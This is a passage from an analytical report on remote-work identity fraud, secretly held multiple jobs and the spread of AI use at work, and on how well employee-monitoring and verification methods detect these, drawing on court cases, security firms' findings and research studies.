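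| Meeting in person with a document | Some evidence | Strong, if the document is genuine | None, unless someone compares the face later |
| Login with a password or key | None | None | Only that somebody has the key |
| Repeated video compared with the hiring picture | None | None | Good evidence of who attends, little of who does the work |

### Stand-ins, altered video and live AI help

Candidates who send a stand-in to an interview or alter the video are lying about their identity, but a candidate who reads an AI system's answers off the screen may be who they say they are and still be lying about their competence.

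North Korean operatives combine these methods. *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, describes operators who ran transcription software and chatbots during interviews and often repeated ChatGPT's answers word for word. They had at least 22 invented personas, some with identity documents from an illegal supplier, and very probably held jobs at ten or more organisations.

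Nobody has a good count of how common interview fraud is among ordinary applicants, and many of the figures come from companies that sell to employers worried about it. The most useful figure is from Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice to executives. In its survey of 3,000 candidates in the second quarter of 2025, 6% admitted posing as someone else in an interview or having someone pose as them. The true share could be higher, since some people presumably didn't admit it. But 6% is only about 180 people, so a modest number of careless answers would change the figure substantially.

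Gartner's better-known claim, that one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028, is a forecast. It is about profiles, not people, which journalists miss when they repeat it. The cell that Nisos studied sent so many applications that a few people could clearly produce a very large share of fake profiles.

Other figures are hard to interpret because they depend on how respondents understood the question. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Rising Risk of Candidate Fraud and How Hiring Teams are Responding* (2026), 41% of security leaders say their organisation has hired a fake candidate. "Fake" might cover anything from a stolen identity to an invented degree. The law firm quotes the figure in its notice of a panel discussion with the head of BrightHire, which sells interview software. Tech Times UK's *It's Like an Autocue* (2026) reports that 92% of employers in Britain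 had suspected or confirmed misconduct in recruitment, including unauthorised use of AI. That figure comes from the Institute of Student Employers, a membership body for companies that recruit graduates.

Employers have responded mostly with more human contact in hiring. Google and Cisco are bringing back in-person interviews, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) cites a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. More than half of the employers had added an extra human interview. Extra interviews slow hiring and do little to catch a stand-in unless the interviewers compare pictures of the candidate. The Virginia company held two interviews, each with a different man.

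### Reading weak signs together

In its October 2026 notice, the FBI advises companies to practise "identity in depth", which adapts the computer security principle of using several barriers because any one of them may fail. The barriers are identity checks, limits on access and watching for odd behaviour, and they continue for as long as the person works there.

The FBI gives two reasons for this. First, the workers can get around any single check. Using E-Verify, requiring a US passport, asking for several documents or checking someone live can only "raise friction" for them, the FBI says. Second, no single sign identifies them reliably, because an impostor's working day looks much like any other remote employee's. They use remote desktop software, which many IT departments install themselves. They also tend to change bank accounts and addresses unusually often and download programs unrelated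 to the job. Each of these signs might be innocent, so the FBI recommends closer scrutiny when several appear together.

The signs are usually spread across departments. The personnel office knows that an employee has changed bank accounts three times, the IT department knows about the remote desktop software, and only the manager has noticed that the employee's voice is different in the afternoon. The FBI therefore wants these teams to share what they know.

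In 2026, Huntress suspected five people at client organisations of being North Korean workers. Their jobs included sales, marketing and health care as well as IT. A February investigation began when an Australian partner grew suspicious of three employees who presented themselves as Chinese. Huntress reviewed six months of account records and found that all three logged in through Astrill, a virtual private network (VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from) that researchers had already linked to North Korean workers, and through a commercial service that resells other people's internet addresses. Less than half of their activity fell within expected business hours, and it peaked at midnight UTC, 9 a.m. in Pyongyang.

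The peak is weak evidence because midnight UTC is also 8 a.m. in China and late morning in Sydney. An honest employee in Shenzhen with an Australian employer could easily show the same pattern. Huntress points out this overlap and adds that many people use VPNs legitimately.

The documents were much stronger evidence. Two of the employees had each stored photographs of an identity card, a passport and an electricity bill in their company accounts. Both passports were issued in Shenzhen one day apart, and both identity cards came from the same police station and had the same validity dates. The passport photographs were taken eight minutes apart with the same model of iPhone. Both electricity bills contained nonsense words and links to a power company in Arizona. The two pictures of the back of the identity card showed the same damage, so they were probably photographs of one physical card.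 Coincidence can hardly explain that, though it might explain why two employees were from the same street.

In August, Huntress examined the laptop of a new employee at a financial company. About four hours after the laptop joined a home wireless network, somebody plugged in a PiKVM, a small device that lets a person control a computer over the internet without installing anything on it. The employee's profile picture was an altered photograph of a stranger. The client then said the employee avoided appearing on camera and had refused to show the room. Huntress searched its other clients' machines for the same kind of equipment and found the sales employee with the replaced photograph, who was 13 days into the job.

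Only that last case began with a search. In the others somebody was already suspicious, so they better show how to confirm a suspicion than how to find an impostor among thousands of staff. Huntress sells the monitoring it describes. It calls the five "likely" North Korean workers, and the evidence that some of the papers were false is much stronger than the evidence about who was behind them.

### Why most flagged workers are honest

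Suppose a company has 10,000 remote staff and 10 of them are impostors. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real proportion. The company flags anyone who shows a particular sign, such as using an unusual VPN, that 80% of impostors and 2% of honest workers show. It flags 8 impostors and about 200 honest workers, so only about 4% of the people flagged are impostors.

An impostor is 40 times as likely as an honest worker to show the sign (80% divided by 2%). But honest workers outnumber impostors by 999 to 1, so among the people who show the sign, honest workers still outnumber impostors by about 25 to 1. Statisticians call the proportion of impostors among everyone checked the base rate. When it is this low, even a good sign flags mostly honest workers.

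Suppose the company has a second sign that is just as good, and flags only people who show both. If honest workers who show the first sign are no more likely than other honest workers to show the second, then 2% of the 200 honest workers remain flagged, or about 4. Of the 8 impostors, 80% remain flagged, or about 6. About 60% of the people flagged are now impostors, but the company misses 4 impostors instead of 2.

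Assuming that the two signs are independent is generous, because an honest employee who spends the winter with family abroad will use a VPN, log in at strange hours, connect from a new address and perhaps ask to be paid into a different account. If a quarter of the honest workers who show the first sign also show the second, about 50 of them are still flagged instead of 4, and only about 11% of flags are right. If everyone who shows one sign shows both, the second sign adds nothing and the company is back at 4%. The VPN and the resold addresses in Huntress's February case are close to this extreme, since both come from hiding a location. The photographs of the card added so much because they have a different origin.

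| Whom the company flags | Impostors flagged, of 10 | Honest workers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with one particular sign | 8 | About 200 | About 4% |
| Anyone with either of two independent signs | Nearly 10 | About 400 | About 2% |
| Only those with both independent signs | About 6 | About 4 | About 60% |
| Only those with both signs, when the signs often occur together | About 6 | About 50 | About 11% |

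The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the company does next. A ten-minute video call with each of the 208 flagged people would take about 35 hours, which is little time for finding eight impostors, and each honest worker would lose ten minutes. Suspending all 208 would be indefensible because 200 of them are honest.

Impostors are probably more common among applicants than among staff, because they apply to so many employers. If 6% of the people at interview were impostors (a Gartner figure not meant for this use), about 72% of flags from the same sign would be right. But interviewers rarely have a sign that good. If they wrongly suspected 20% of honest candidates instead of 2%, only about one suspicion in five would be right.

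### The cost to honest workers

The FBI warns that aggressive controls bring "unusually high risks of generating false positives", and there is some evidence that employers already make such mistakes. Cawley (2026), in *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*, reports a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates they mistook for AI. This is a share of recruiters, so it does not show how many applicants they wrongly rejected. Recruiters have probably made more of these mistakes than they know about, because rejected candidates seldom get a chance to correct them. The FBI recommends that a person properly review each case and that companies adjust their methods as they learn which suspicions were right.

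E-Verify, like the lists of suspicious names, may cause problems for people whose identities have been stolen. A spokesman for US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which runs the system, told CBS News that staff now stop it from automatically accepting Social Security numbers known to have been used fraudulently. This protects the number's owner against the next thief, but presumably the owner won't get automatic approval either. Even without theft, the system sometimes fails to match people who changed their name when they married or became citizens. If they don't resolve the mismatch with the government, their employer receives an instruction to dismiss them.

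Some checks fall more heavily on people with certain names or origins. The July alert lists clumsy, machine-translated language in a profile as a warning sign, but also says that North Koreans can use language models to write convincingly. Screening for clumsy language will therefore flag honest people writing in their second language and miss impostors who use these models. A Manchester recruiter described signs of live AI help to Tech Times UK, such as delays, filler phrases and unnatural wording, but nervous candidates and second-language speakers produce all of these too.

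American law limits how employers can act on their suspicions. *E-Verify's Status Change Report Just Got a Lot Bigger*, from an immigration law firm's site, Visaserve, points out that under the I-9 rules employers may not demand one valid document over another or single out certain employees for extra scrutiny. Those rules are hard to reconcile with the FBI's suggestion of requiring a US passport, which many citizens do not have and lawful foreign workers cannot get. An employer can avoid much of the problem by letting every new hire choose which valid documents to show, then comparing each person's face with the documents they chose. This does not make an unreliable warning sign accurate, but it stops managers from checking only the people who seem foreign.

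Biometric checks raise a separate objection about privacy. UC Alternative, which completes I-9 forms for employers, has new hires take a live selfie that software matches to their document, before an expert reviews the papers by video. This is quick and makes it harder to use someone else's passport, but an outside company then handles scans of people's faces, which, unlike passwords, can't be changed after a leak. Many employers could instead have a manager keep one picture from the hiring interview and compare it with the person on a later call, which is less precise but doesn't create a database.

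In-person checks are hardest on the people who live furthest from an office, including those who work remotely because of a disability or because they care for someone. Since August 2023, employers enrolled in E-Verify have been able to inspect documents remotely, according to Fragomen (2023), an immigration law firm. One reason the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave for the change was that workers would no longer have to travel to a worksite. Employers who bring back in-person interviews make that travel necessary again.

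Employers can keep most of the benefit at lower cost. Huntress suggests they consider requiring notarised identity documents, which a new hire can usually arrange close to home. NIST recommends offering several ways to prove identity, including trained referees for people who lack the usual papers and references who can vouch for an applicant. Each extra option gives fraudsters another target, so NIST also requires all of them to provide comparable assurance. For a job with access to source code or customers' money, the employer can pay for the new hire to travel to an in-person check.

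## Holding several remote jobs at once

A worker can pass every identity check and still be working for another company the same afternoon. The engineer in the test cases does this and fails only on exclusivity. American writers usually call the practice overemployment, and British investigators call it polygamous working.

### A forum for people with a secret second job

Much of what outsiders know about people who choose to hold several remote jobs comes from one online community. It began with Overemployed.com, a blog that an American technology worker launched in April 2021 under the pseudonym Isaac. According to Hot Air's *The double lives of white-collar workers with two jobs* (2021), he heard about layoffs at his company, looked for another job and found that he could keep both. WorkLife (2023) reports that he had meant to keep both only until the end of the month.

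By November 2021 the community's group on the chat service Discord had 6,500 members. Two years later its Discord and Reddit groups had around 300,000 between them. *Bosses are catching on to their 'overemployed' staff* (Fore, 2025) reported that the Reddit forum alone had more than 430,000 in July 2025. Anyone can join out of curiosity, so these numbers measure interest in the idea, not how many people have two jobs. The community's motto also changed, from two remote jobs in 2023 to "multiple jobs" by 2025.

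The stated aim is "financial freedom", but members talk about security nearly as much as money. Overemployed's home page offers freedom from office politics and layoffs along with the extra income. Entrepreneur describes a worker named Roque, who had been at IBM for less than a year when a recruiter from Meta called. He kept the first job when he took the second because he didn't want one company to decide whether he had work. In the BBC's *Why they are a problem for the public sector*, a worker called Imtiaz says people do the same in British public bodies because salaries are low and they are desperate.

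Most accounts of holding several remote jobs come from anonymous people with an obvious reason to boast, but a few have some backing. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal checked the offer letters, contracts, pay stubs and company emails of the workers it profiled, according to Ladders. Most of these workers expected to earn between $200,000 and nearly $600,000 that year, and some said they worked up to 100 hours a week across two jobs.

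More recent accounts describe much shorter weeks. For *Workers are making over $1 million by secretly holding down multiple gigs*, Fore (2026) interviewed two people who supplied documents showing their employment. One had three jobs paying about $725,000 in total, had once held five, and credited AI tools that wrote emails, compiled meeting notes and drafted documents. The other did two jobs in health care technology within 40 hours a week. As early as April 2023, *ChatGPT and its ilk are making it easier for remote workers* (Mollman, 2023) repeated a Vice report about an Ohio technology worker who went from two jobs to four after starting to use ChatGPT. Fortune, which published all three articles, could not verify the Ohio worker's account.

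The 100-hour and 40-hour weeks come from different people in different jobs, so they don't show that AI cut the hours. Documents can prove that someone has three employers, but not how long the work takes or how much of it AI does. Some of the slack also predates AI tools. The forum's standing advice is that a capable person in the right job can exceed expectations in a few hours a week, and the worker with three jobs described corporate life as mostly "fluff". AI probably increases the number of jobs that can be done in so little time.

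One member quoted in Fore's 2025 article urged others to lie and use AI in technical interviews, which can also make a candidate's claim of competence false.

### How many people do it

About 5.2% of American workers had more than one job in April 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in Moneywise's *From $110,000 in one job to nearly $750,000 with 5 jobs*. Hardly any of them are overemployed, and most have no reason to hide their second job. The average person with two jobs works 35 hours at the first and about 13.5 at the second, which looks more like an office job plus weekend shifts.

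Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z doesn’t want your full-time job. They want several part-time roles*, cites a 2026 study of more than 41 million shifts by Deputy, a company that sells shift-scheduling software. Angelo reports that multiple jobholding in Deputy's data was at its highest in over a decade, and that Gen Z workers made up 55% of those doing it. Someone who works in a café and a shop can't easily do both jobs at the same time, so the figures are some evidence about the cost of living but very little about whether people work for only one employer at a time.

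The best-known figure for secret full-time jobs comes from an early 2023 survey by the job site Monster, in which 37% of workers said they had more than one full-time job. This is about seven times the official share of workers with a second job of any size, so either the respondents were very unusual or many of them read the question loosely. The sample is also suspect because Fortune (2023) found that a member of the Overemployed forum had posted the survey link there on the day Monster sent it out. Some members may have followed the link and pushed the number up, but others called it a trap and warned people not to admit anything.

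If all of the forum's 430,000 members were Americans secretly holding two full-time jobs, they would be about 0.3% of the American workforce. This is a rough check rather than an estimate, because many people do this without joining a forum, and many members have one job or none. But a true figure near 37% is very hard to believe.

Britain's Cabinet Office told the BBC that its anti-fraud data matching had found 301 public employees with undeclared jobs since 2016, and that it had recovered £1.35 million in salary, or about £4,500 each. The count is a minimum because the exercise compares payroll and other records only from the organisations that take part, so it will usually miss a council officer who also works for a software company.

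### Soham Parekh and the public employees

On 2 July 2025 Suhail Doshi, who founded the software companies Playground and Mixpanel, warned on X about an engineer in India named Soham Parekh. In the post, which Black Enterprise reproduces, Doshi wrote that Parekh worked for three or four startups at a time and had been "preying on YC companies", meaning startups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. Doshi had fired Parekh about a year earlier, in Parekh's first week. Fortune could not verify the accusation (Fore, 2025).

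Any one of the startups could have checked Parekh's name, face and skill without finding a problem, because the evidence of his other jobs was on the other startups' payrolls, which it couldn't see. The overlap became public because one angry founder named him. That is a crude way to share information, since a mistaken accusation would have spread just as far.

Public bodies have a better method because they can compare payrolls. Investigators found Bryn Howells, a surveyor in Gloucestershire, through one such comparison. *How to Spot Polygamous Working* (Kimbell, 2026) summarises a talk by two of them, Emma Cathcart and Mark Squibbs. Between February 2022 and June 2023, Howells worked for two councils and a council-owned company at the same time, on contracts that added up to 111 hours a week. A fourth job, through an agency, raised the total to 148 hours, but the prosecution left it out.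 He sent each employer timesheets showing nine-to-five days.

A jury convicted Howells of nine fraud offences and the judge jailed him for three years. He was appealing in April 2026. The prosecution valued the fraud at more than £236,500, the total the three employers had paid in salary, pension and national insurance, without deducting anything for the work he did.

In the spring of 2023, Kashim Chowdhury had five full-time public-sector jobs with a total of 183 contracted hours a week, 15 more than there are in a week, according to Eichler (2026), in *Fraudster simultaneously held five public sector roles*. He told employers that he had to work from home to care for his ill mother. He also used sick notes to manage the overlap, and earned almost £350,000 from eight employers in about three and a half years, according to Allingham and Reynolds (2026), in *Fraudster who juggled health civil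 servant roles faces jail*. A London jury convicted him in November 2026, and the prosecution suggested a sentence of three to six years.

A smaller case in New York State had not gone to trial when the press reported it. Investigators accuse Mehul Goswami, a remote employee of the state's Office of Information Technology Services, of also working as a contractor for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries from March 2022. NDTV's *Indian Man "Earns" Rs 40 Lakh By Moonlighting In US* puts the alleged misuse of public money at $50,000. The charge is grand larceny, and HRKatha reports that the court released him to await trial. Thousands of people have a government job and some outside work, so the case depends on whether the state paid him for hours he spent working for GlobalFoundries.

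### From a second job to a fraud

No federal law in the United States forbids or protects holding a second job. There is no problem if both employers know and agree, and there is usually no breach if the contract doesn't mention outside work and the hours don't overlap. Even then, an American employer who dislikes the arrangement can generally dismiss the worker.

A breach of contract is more likely when the employer has asked for exclusivity in writing. Sally Bodom worked for Barnet and Croydon councils in London, and Barnet Council says that both contracts prohibited undeclared jobs that could interfere with her duties. Cathcart, who investigates these cases for a living, argues that secretly holding overlapping full-time jobs also breaches the duty of mutual trust and confidence, which is part of every British employment contract even when unwritten. An employment tribunal would still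 consider the details of each case. A breach usually leads to dismissal, and perhaps a civil claim for money, rather than prison.

Fraud also requires dishonesty. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 says a person can commit fraud by making a false representation, failing to disclose information they have a legal duty to disclose, or abusing a position of trust. Prosecutors have used all three against people with several jobs. Howells was convicted of six counts of fraud by false representation and three of fraud by failing to disclose information. Beatrice Eduah, a social worker paid by three councils at once, pleaded guilty to fraud by abuse of position, according to Suffolk County Council's *Former agency social worker sentenced for fraud* (2025).

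The false statement is often a timesheet. Squibbs and Cathcart said Howells received the 36-month sentence for false timesheets and 24 months, which the judge could have suspended, for failures to disclose. American prosecutors also rely on timesheets. Crissy Monique Baker worked for the federal housing department and two government contractors at once, and billed as many as 26 hours in one day. She pleaded guilty to making false claims and received a year's probation. In April 2026 Nehemie Almonor pleaded guilty to wire fraud over timecards that covered the same hours for a private company and several federal agencies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Teleworkaholic pleads guilty to claiming to work multiple government jobs at once*.

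A salaried engineer at a private company may never fill in a timesheet. If nobody asked about other work, they may have broken the contract without telling a specific lie, which would leave a prosecutor with much less evidence. This and payroll matching are likely reasons why prosecutions cluster in the public sector. Cathcart recommends asking every employee plainly whether they have another job, for whom and for how many hours. An honest answer gives the employer a chance to object, and a false one is much easier to prove than a vague omission.

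### "Not for hours worked"

Members of the community argue that employers pay for results, that members deliver those results, and that they can therefore sell the time left over. The health care technology worker said, "They're hiring me for my knowledge and my expertise, not for hours worked." Members don't usually defend lying on timesheets.

Some managers agree. Kevin O'Leary, an investor on the television programme Shark Tank, said in 2023 that a boss who sets a Friday deadline doesn't care when the work happens. Salaried staff also tend to work late without extra pay when a project needs it, so it is a little self-serving for an employer to treat hours as flexible only when that means working longer.

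Many jobs pay people partly to be available. A social worker, for example, is paid to pick up the phone when a client is in danger, even if few calls come in. Howells told the court that his timesheets recorded the hours he had made himself "available" (Swallow, *Man with four council jobs at once guilty of fraud*). A person can be available to three employers at once only if no more than one of them calls at a time.

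A freelancer on a fixed price is paid only for results, but gives up sick pay, paid holidays and a salary in weeks when there is little to do. An employee with a secret second job wants a freelancer's freedom while keeping an employee's protections. Chowdhury's sick notes are the extreme case, since he used one employer's sick pay system to manage his work for the others.

The claim that these workers deliver results is hard to test because the evidence is skewed both ways. Members who call themselves excellent workers are judging themselves, and people who end up in court may be worse at their jobs than those nobody notices. Both of Bodom's employers had complained that she was hard to reach and slow to write reports. Howells said his work was so good that the councils had saved money. Cathcart said he did just enough to keep the deception going, yet the councils gave one another references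 for him. Garcia (2025) reports in *Questions raised over multiple jobs fraudster* that the case led people to ask, reasonably, how long some council jobs take.

Baker told the judge that she had used "exceptional time management" to finish every task and so had deprived the government of nothing. ClearanceJobs (2025) argues that good performance does not excuse false billing. That is right about the crime, since the court had to decide whether she had lied about her hours, and she had, but it doesn't show that her work was bad.

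Even good individual work can leave gaps for other people to fill. The forum member with five jobs, whose account Fortune could not verify, described solving a few hard problems every two weeks while skipping daily calls and company meetings. A colleague then has to answer new hires' questions and review urgent changes. Their manager considers both employees acceptable and doesn't notice that one is doing part of the other's job.

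Even if the work is excellent and no colleague suffers, the worker may not be free to sell the spare time to just anyone. An engineer who writes pricing software for two competing shops knows both shops' plans and can't ignore one shop's plans while working for the other. AI adds a practical risk, because a worker who uses one personal AI account for both jobs may paste both companies' code or customer lists into it. An employer can judge these conflicts only if it knows about the other job.

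The community's strongest reply is that executives often sit on other companies' boards while running their own, so a programmer should be able to divide a week too. Elon Musk has led both Tesla and SpaceX for well over a decade. The usual answer is that a board seat takes a few days a quarter and that everyone knows about it. Directors disclose their other positions and are supposed to stay out of decisions where they have a conflict. Musk's case is harder to answer because he has two very large jobs, but Tesla's shareholders know about SpaceX and can sell their shares.

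This comparison weakens the case for a blanket ban on outside work more than it supports holding a second job in secret. Companies clearly tolerate divided attention in some cases, and it is reasonable to ask why they mostly allow it for people at the top. But executives have permission, which people with secret second jobs do not. Lewis Maleh, who runs a recruitment agency, objects to a second full-time job "unless the company is okay with it". The barrister for the councils that employed Howells said they would not have hired him if he had told them about his other jobs.

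Workers who hide a second job argue that they would lose a job if they asked permission, even when the arrangement does no harm, and that companies also plan layoffs in secret. Both points are often true, but they explain the secrecy better than they justify it, because the other company and the colleagues who cover the gaps had no part in planning layoffs.

### Why workers hide the time AI saves

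Even workers with only one job can have reason to hide how much they can do. Economists call it the ratchet effect when people who show that they can do more are given a higher target, which then stays high. The idea comes from studies of Soviet planning, where a factory that beat its quota one year could expect a bigger one the next, so sensible managers took care not to beat it by much. Factory workers on piece rates have often held back for a similar reason, fearing that high earnings would lead the company to cut the rate per piece.

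AI makes it easier to hold several office jobs at once. Managers used to know roughly how long a report took because everyone needed about a week to write one. Now a worker may finish a report on the first day without anyone else knowing.

Suppose a job takes 40 hours a week and pays $2,000, and AI cuts the time to 16 hours, including checking the work. If the worker tells the employer, the target rises to 2.5 times its old level (40 divided by 16) and the pay stays the same.

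| What the worker does | Hours a week | Pay a week | Pay per hour | Output, with the old job as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | 40 | $2,000 | $50 | 1 |
| Tells the employer | 40 | $2,000 | $50 | 2.5 |
| Says nothing | 16 | $2,000 | $125 | 1 |
| Secretly takes a second job of the same kind | 32 | $4,000 | $125 | 1 for each employer |

Suppose AI cuts a 40-hour-a-week job to 16 hours. If the worker tells the employer, they still work 40 hours for the same pay, and the employer gets one and a half extra jobs' worth of output at no extra cost. A worker who doesn't tell the employer gains 24 free hours a week, and can take a second job of the same kind, which doubles their pay and still leaves eight of those hours free.

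A worker who takes a second job risks losing both. If discovery means 26 weeks without work, the worker loses $52,000 of pay from the original job, the same amount the second job pays in 26 weeks. On these numbers, anyone who expects to go undetected for much more than half a year comes out ahead in cash, if dismissal is the worst that happens. Someone who has signed false timesheets faces much worse, including repaying the salary. The judge in Baker's case ordered her to repay $255,866.99, according to The Washington Times (2025).

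The table also makes a second job look easier than it is, because it assumes that every task shrinks equally, and meetings don't shrink. If 10 of the 40 hours are calls and meetings, AI must cut the other 30 hours to six for the job to take 16. A worker with two such jobs has 20 hours of meetings a week, some of them at the same time. This may be why Jerry Jacobs, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the practice will last. He thinks it is hard to convince one employer that you are doing your job while most of your energy goes to another.

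### Paying people to say so

A freelancer on a fixed price owns the 24 hours saved by using AI, while a client who pays by the hour owes nothing for time nobody worked. Salaried work falls between these cases, and most people signed their contracts before the question came up. The employer can argue that it bought 40 hours and pays for any mistakes the AI makes. The worker can argue that they found the method, perhaps using a subscription they pay for themselves. Whether using AI without disclosing it is wrong in itself is a separate question about personal performance. Where the contract specifies hours, the employer probably has the stronger contractual claim. But it can't claim time it doesn't know about, so in practice it may have to pay workers to disclose the time they save.

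The salary needed to get a worker to disclose the time saving depends on what the worker would otherwise do with that time. Suppose the worker values a free hour at $50, the same as the old wage. Staying silent then gives the worker free time worth $1,200 a week, so the worker would need at least $3,200 a week to disclose the saving and go back to 40 full hours. The employer used to pay $5,000 for that much output, so any weekly salary between $3,200 and $5,000 leaves both better off.

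A worker who is ready to take a second job needs higher pay to choose one honest job instead. That worker can earn $4,000 for 32 hours, so an honest 40-hour week has to pay about $4,400 to match it. This is still under $5,000, but it leaves less to share. Fear of discovery or a dislike of lying to two managers every day lowers the $4,400.

These sums assume that the employer wants 2.5 times as much work, which is often untrue. A company has one set of accounts to close each month, however quickly its staff can close them. If ten people did that work before, four can do it now, and a worker who reveals the saving may put six colleagues out of a job. A bonus for that worker would not compensate the six. The employer could instead share the time saved, for example by cutting the week to 28 hours at full pay and raising the target by 75%. The worker would then get 12 free hours openly instead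 of 24 in secret. Plenty of people would accept that for the peace of mind, though probably not those committed to holding several jobs.

The employer also has to keep its word. Once it knows the job takes 16 hours, it can raise the target again at the next review, or hire someone new who will produce the higher output for $2,000. A worker who expects this will stay quiet whatever the employer promises. A written commitment to leave the target unchanged for, say, two years would help, and so would paying for the information up front. If the worker expects the secret to last another 26 weeks, it is worth about $31,200 to them (26 times $1,200). An employer that wants the extra output, worth $3,000 a week at the old price, would earn back a payment of that size in about eleven weeks.

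The secret of how little time a job takes with AI loses value as more colleagues use the same tools, because sooner or later one of them will reveal it. Workers therefore have a reason to accept an offer to disclose it early, and employers have a reason to wait and pay nothing. But waiting also teaches staff to hide the next time saving, and by then some of them may have found a second job.

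## Monitoring activity: what it shows about who is working

Instead of paying staff to reveal their spare hours, an employer can try to watch them. Monitoring software, which critics call bossware, reports activity on a work computer or phone to the employer. *The Illusion Of Control* (Dennerline, 2026), an opinion piece, puts the share of companies that monitor their staff at 80%. That figure is hard to check. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) found no representative American survey later than 2007, when the share was about half.

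### What the tools record

The simplest tools are time trackers, which count the hours an employee is logged in or has a timer running. Activity trackers also record which programs and websites were open, and many count keystrokes and mouse movements. These tools record only what happens on the computer, so an employer who infers from the data that the employee was there working is assuming that no other person or software produced the activity.

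Screenshots are better evidence, because a manager can see whether the open document relates to the job. They may also show an AI chatbot open in another window. Login records show when an account connected, from which device and roughly where, though a laptop farm can fake the location.

These tools are not very good at detecting a second job, because an employee with two jobs normally has two laptops and each employer monitors only its own. A manager may notice long periods of inactivity, but a dentist's appointment or a report the employee read on paper would explain them too.

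Cameras give much stronger evidence of who is there. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) describes a New Jersey lawsuit against Sutherland Healthcare Solutions. Glennis Von Sander-Timinski alleges that the company fired her after she objected to software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day, or every three minutes of an eight-hour shift. She says her doctor linked the monitoring to anxiety and lupus flare-ups. Such pictures would have exposed the Vong scheme within minutes. But an employee who faces the camera all day may still be leaving the work to an AI agent.

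| Tool | What it records | What the employer infers | Claims it bears on (the others stay open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and activity tracker | Hours, programs, websites | The employee spent the day on the job | Exclusivity, weakly |
| Keyboard and mouse measures | Keystrokes, clicks, movements | The employee is at the desk | Exclusivity, weakly |
| Screenshots | What is on the screen | The activity belongs to this job | Exclusivity and personal performance, both weakly |
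| Webcam pictures | A face at intervals | The person hired is present | Identity, and exclusivity weakly |
| Login and location records | Times, devices, addresses | The account is where the employee should be | Identity, weakly |
| Payroll database | Other employers and pay periods | The employee has another job | Exclusivity, strongly |

### Faked keystrokes and second salaries

In May 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen people from its wealth and investment management unit. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for 'Simulation of Keyboard Activity'* (2024) reports that the bank's filings with FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, gave the reason as "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". Mouse jigglers, devices that keep a cursor moving, cost less than $20 on Amazon.

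InvestmentNews points out that the filings don't make clear whether the staff were working from home. The quoted wording also doesn't indicate whether any work was late or missing. Some of the staff may have been idle, and others may have finished early and wanted to look busy. Faking activity was dishonest either way, but outsiders can't tell how much work the bank lost.

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had better evidence when it fired 24 people in October 2022 for having second jobs. Its product The Work Number is a database of employment records that covers about 105 million American workers and sometimes includes weekly pay. According to Tech.co's *Equifax Fires 24 Employees for Working a Second Job*, the company checked the records of more than 1,000 of its employees and contractors for overlapping pay periods and found 25 people with a second job. That is at most 2.5%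 of those it checked. Equifax may have picked people it already suspected, so the share among all its staff could well be lower.

Equifax also used weaker signs. Tech Newsday's *Equifax fires 24 for overemployment* (2022) reports that the company tagged employees who spent less than 13 hours a week connected to its private network, and flagged 283 contractors on suspicion of dual employment. Short connection times prove little, since many office tasks don't need the network.

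Equifax said that second jobs were not the only reason for the dismissals. It told Business Insider that the other jobs did not conflict with its business but took hours that staff owed to Equifax. One man had a part-time job that Equifax knew about, but he also did an undisclosed job for another company at an Equifax office, on that company's laptop.

A payroll match shows that somebody received two salaries. It doesn't show when the person worked, and it misses freelance invoices, foreign employers and any company that doesn't share its records. It could also implicate an innocent person whose identity an impostor stole to work at another company. An employer therefore needs to ask the employee about a match before acting on it.

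### Whether monitoring improves work

Siegel and colleagues found effectively no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1) when they combined 70 separate samples of people from earlier studies in a meta-analysis. Before they began, they had registered a prediction that matched the usual argument for monitoring, that people work harder when somebody can see them.

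The other effects were small. Monitoring was associated with lower job satisfaction (−0.10), more stress (0.11) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour (0.09), such as working less than agreed or wasting the company's resources. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the differences between people, so these results don't support the view that monitoring ruins most workplaces either. The true effects may be larger, because Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies understate them. In one such study, students spent five minutes putting wooden pegs into a box.

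A second meta-analysis in 2022, led by the management researcher Daniel Ravid, covered more than 23,000 people and also found no link between monitoring and performance, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. The two meta-analyses probably share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

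Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, report a newer field experiment with 434 remote workers hired on Upwork. They divided the workers into high and low performers, then randomly chose who had to keep using monitoring software and whether workers heard a reason based on their performance. Monitoring had no significant effect on average.

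Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* reports that low performers who had to keep the software without being told why produced about 17% less than those who could switch it off. But high performers who could switch it off without being told why also produced 17% less than those who kept it. The experiment had three groups at each of two performance levels, or about 72 people per group if the groups were equal, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The experiment is better evidence that unexplained decisions about monitoring do harm than that monitoring itself does.

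Monitoring can also displace a person's own reasons for being honest. Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, found that giving remote gig workers an ethics code reduced misconduct, but telling them they were being monitored largely cancelled that benefit, apparently because they felt less trusted. Fair treatment seems to reduce such effects. Advisory Board (2022) summarises experiments in which monitored people kept more of their sense of moral responsibility when the experimenter treated them respectfully.

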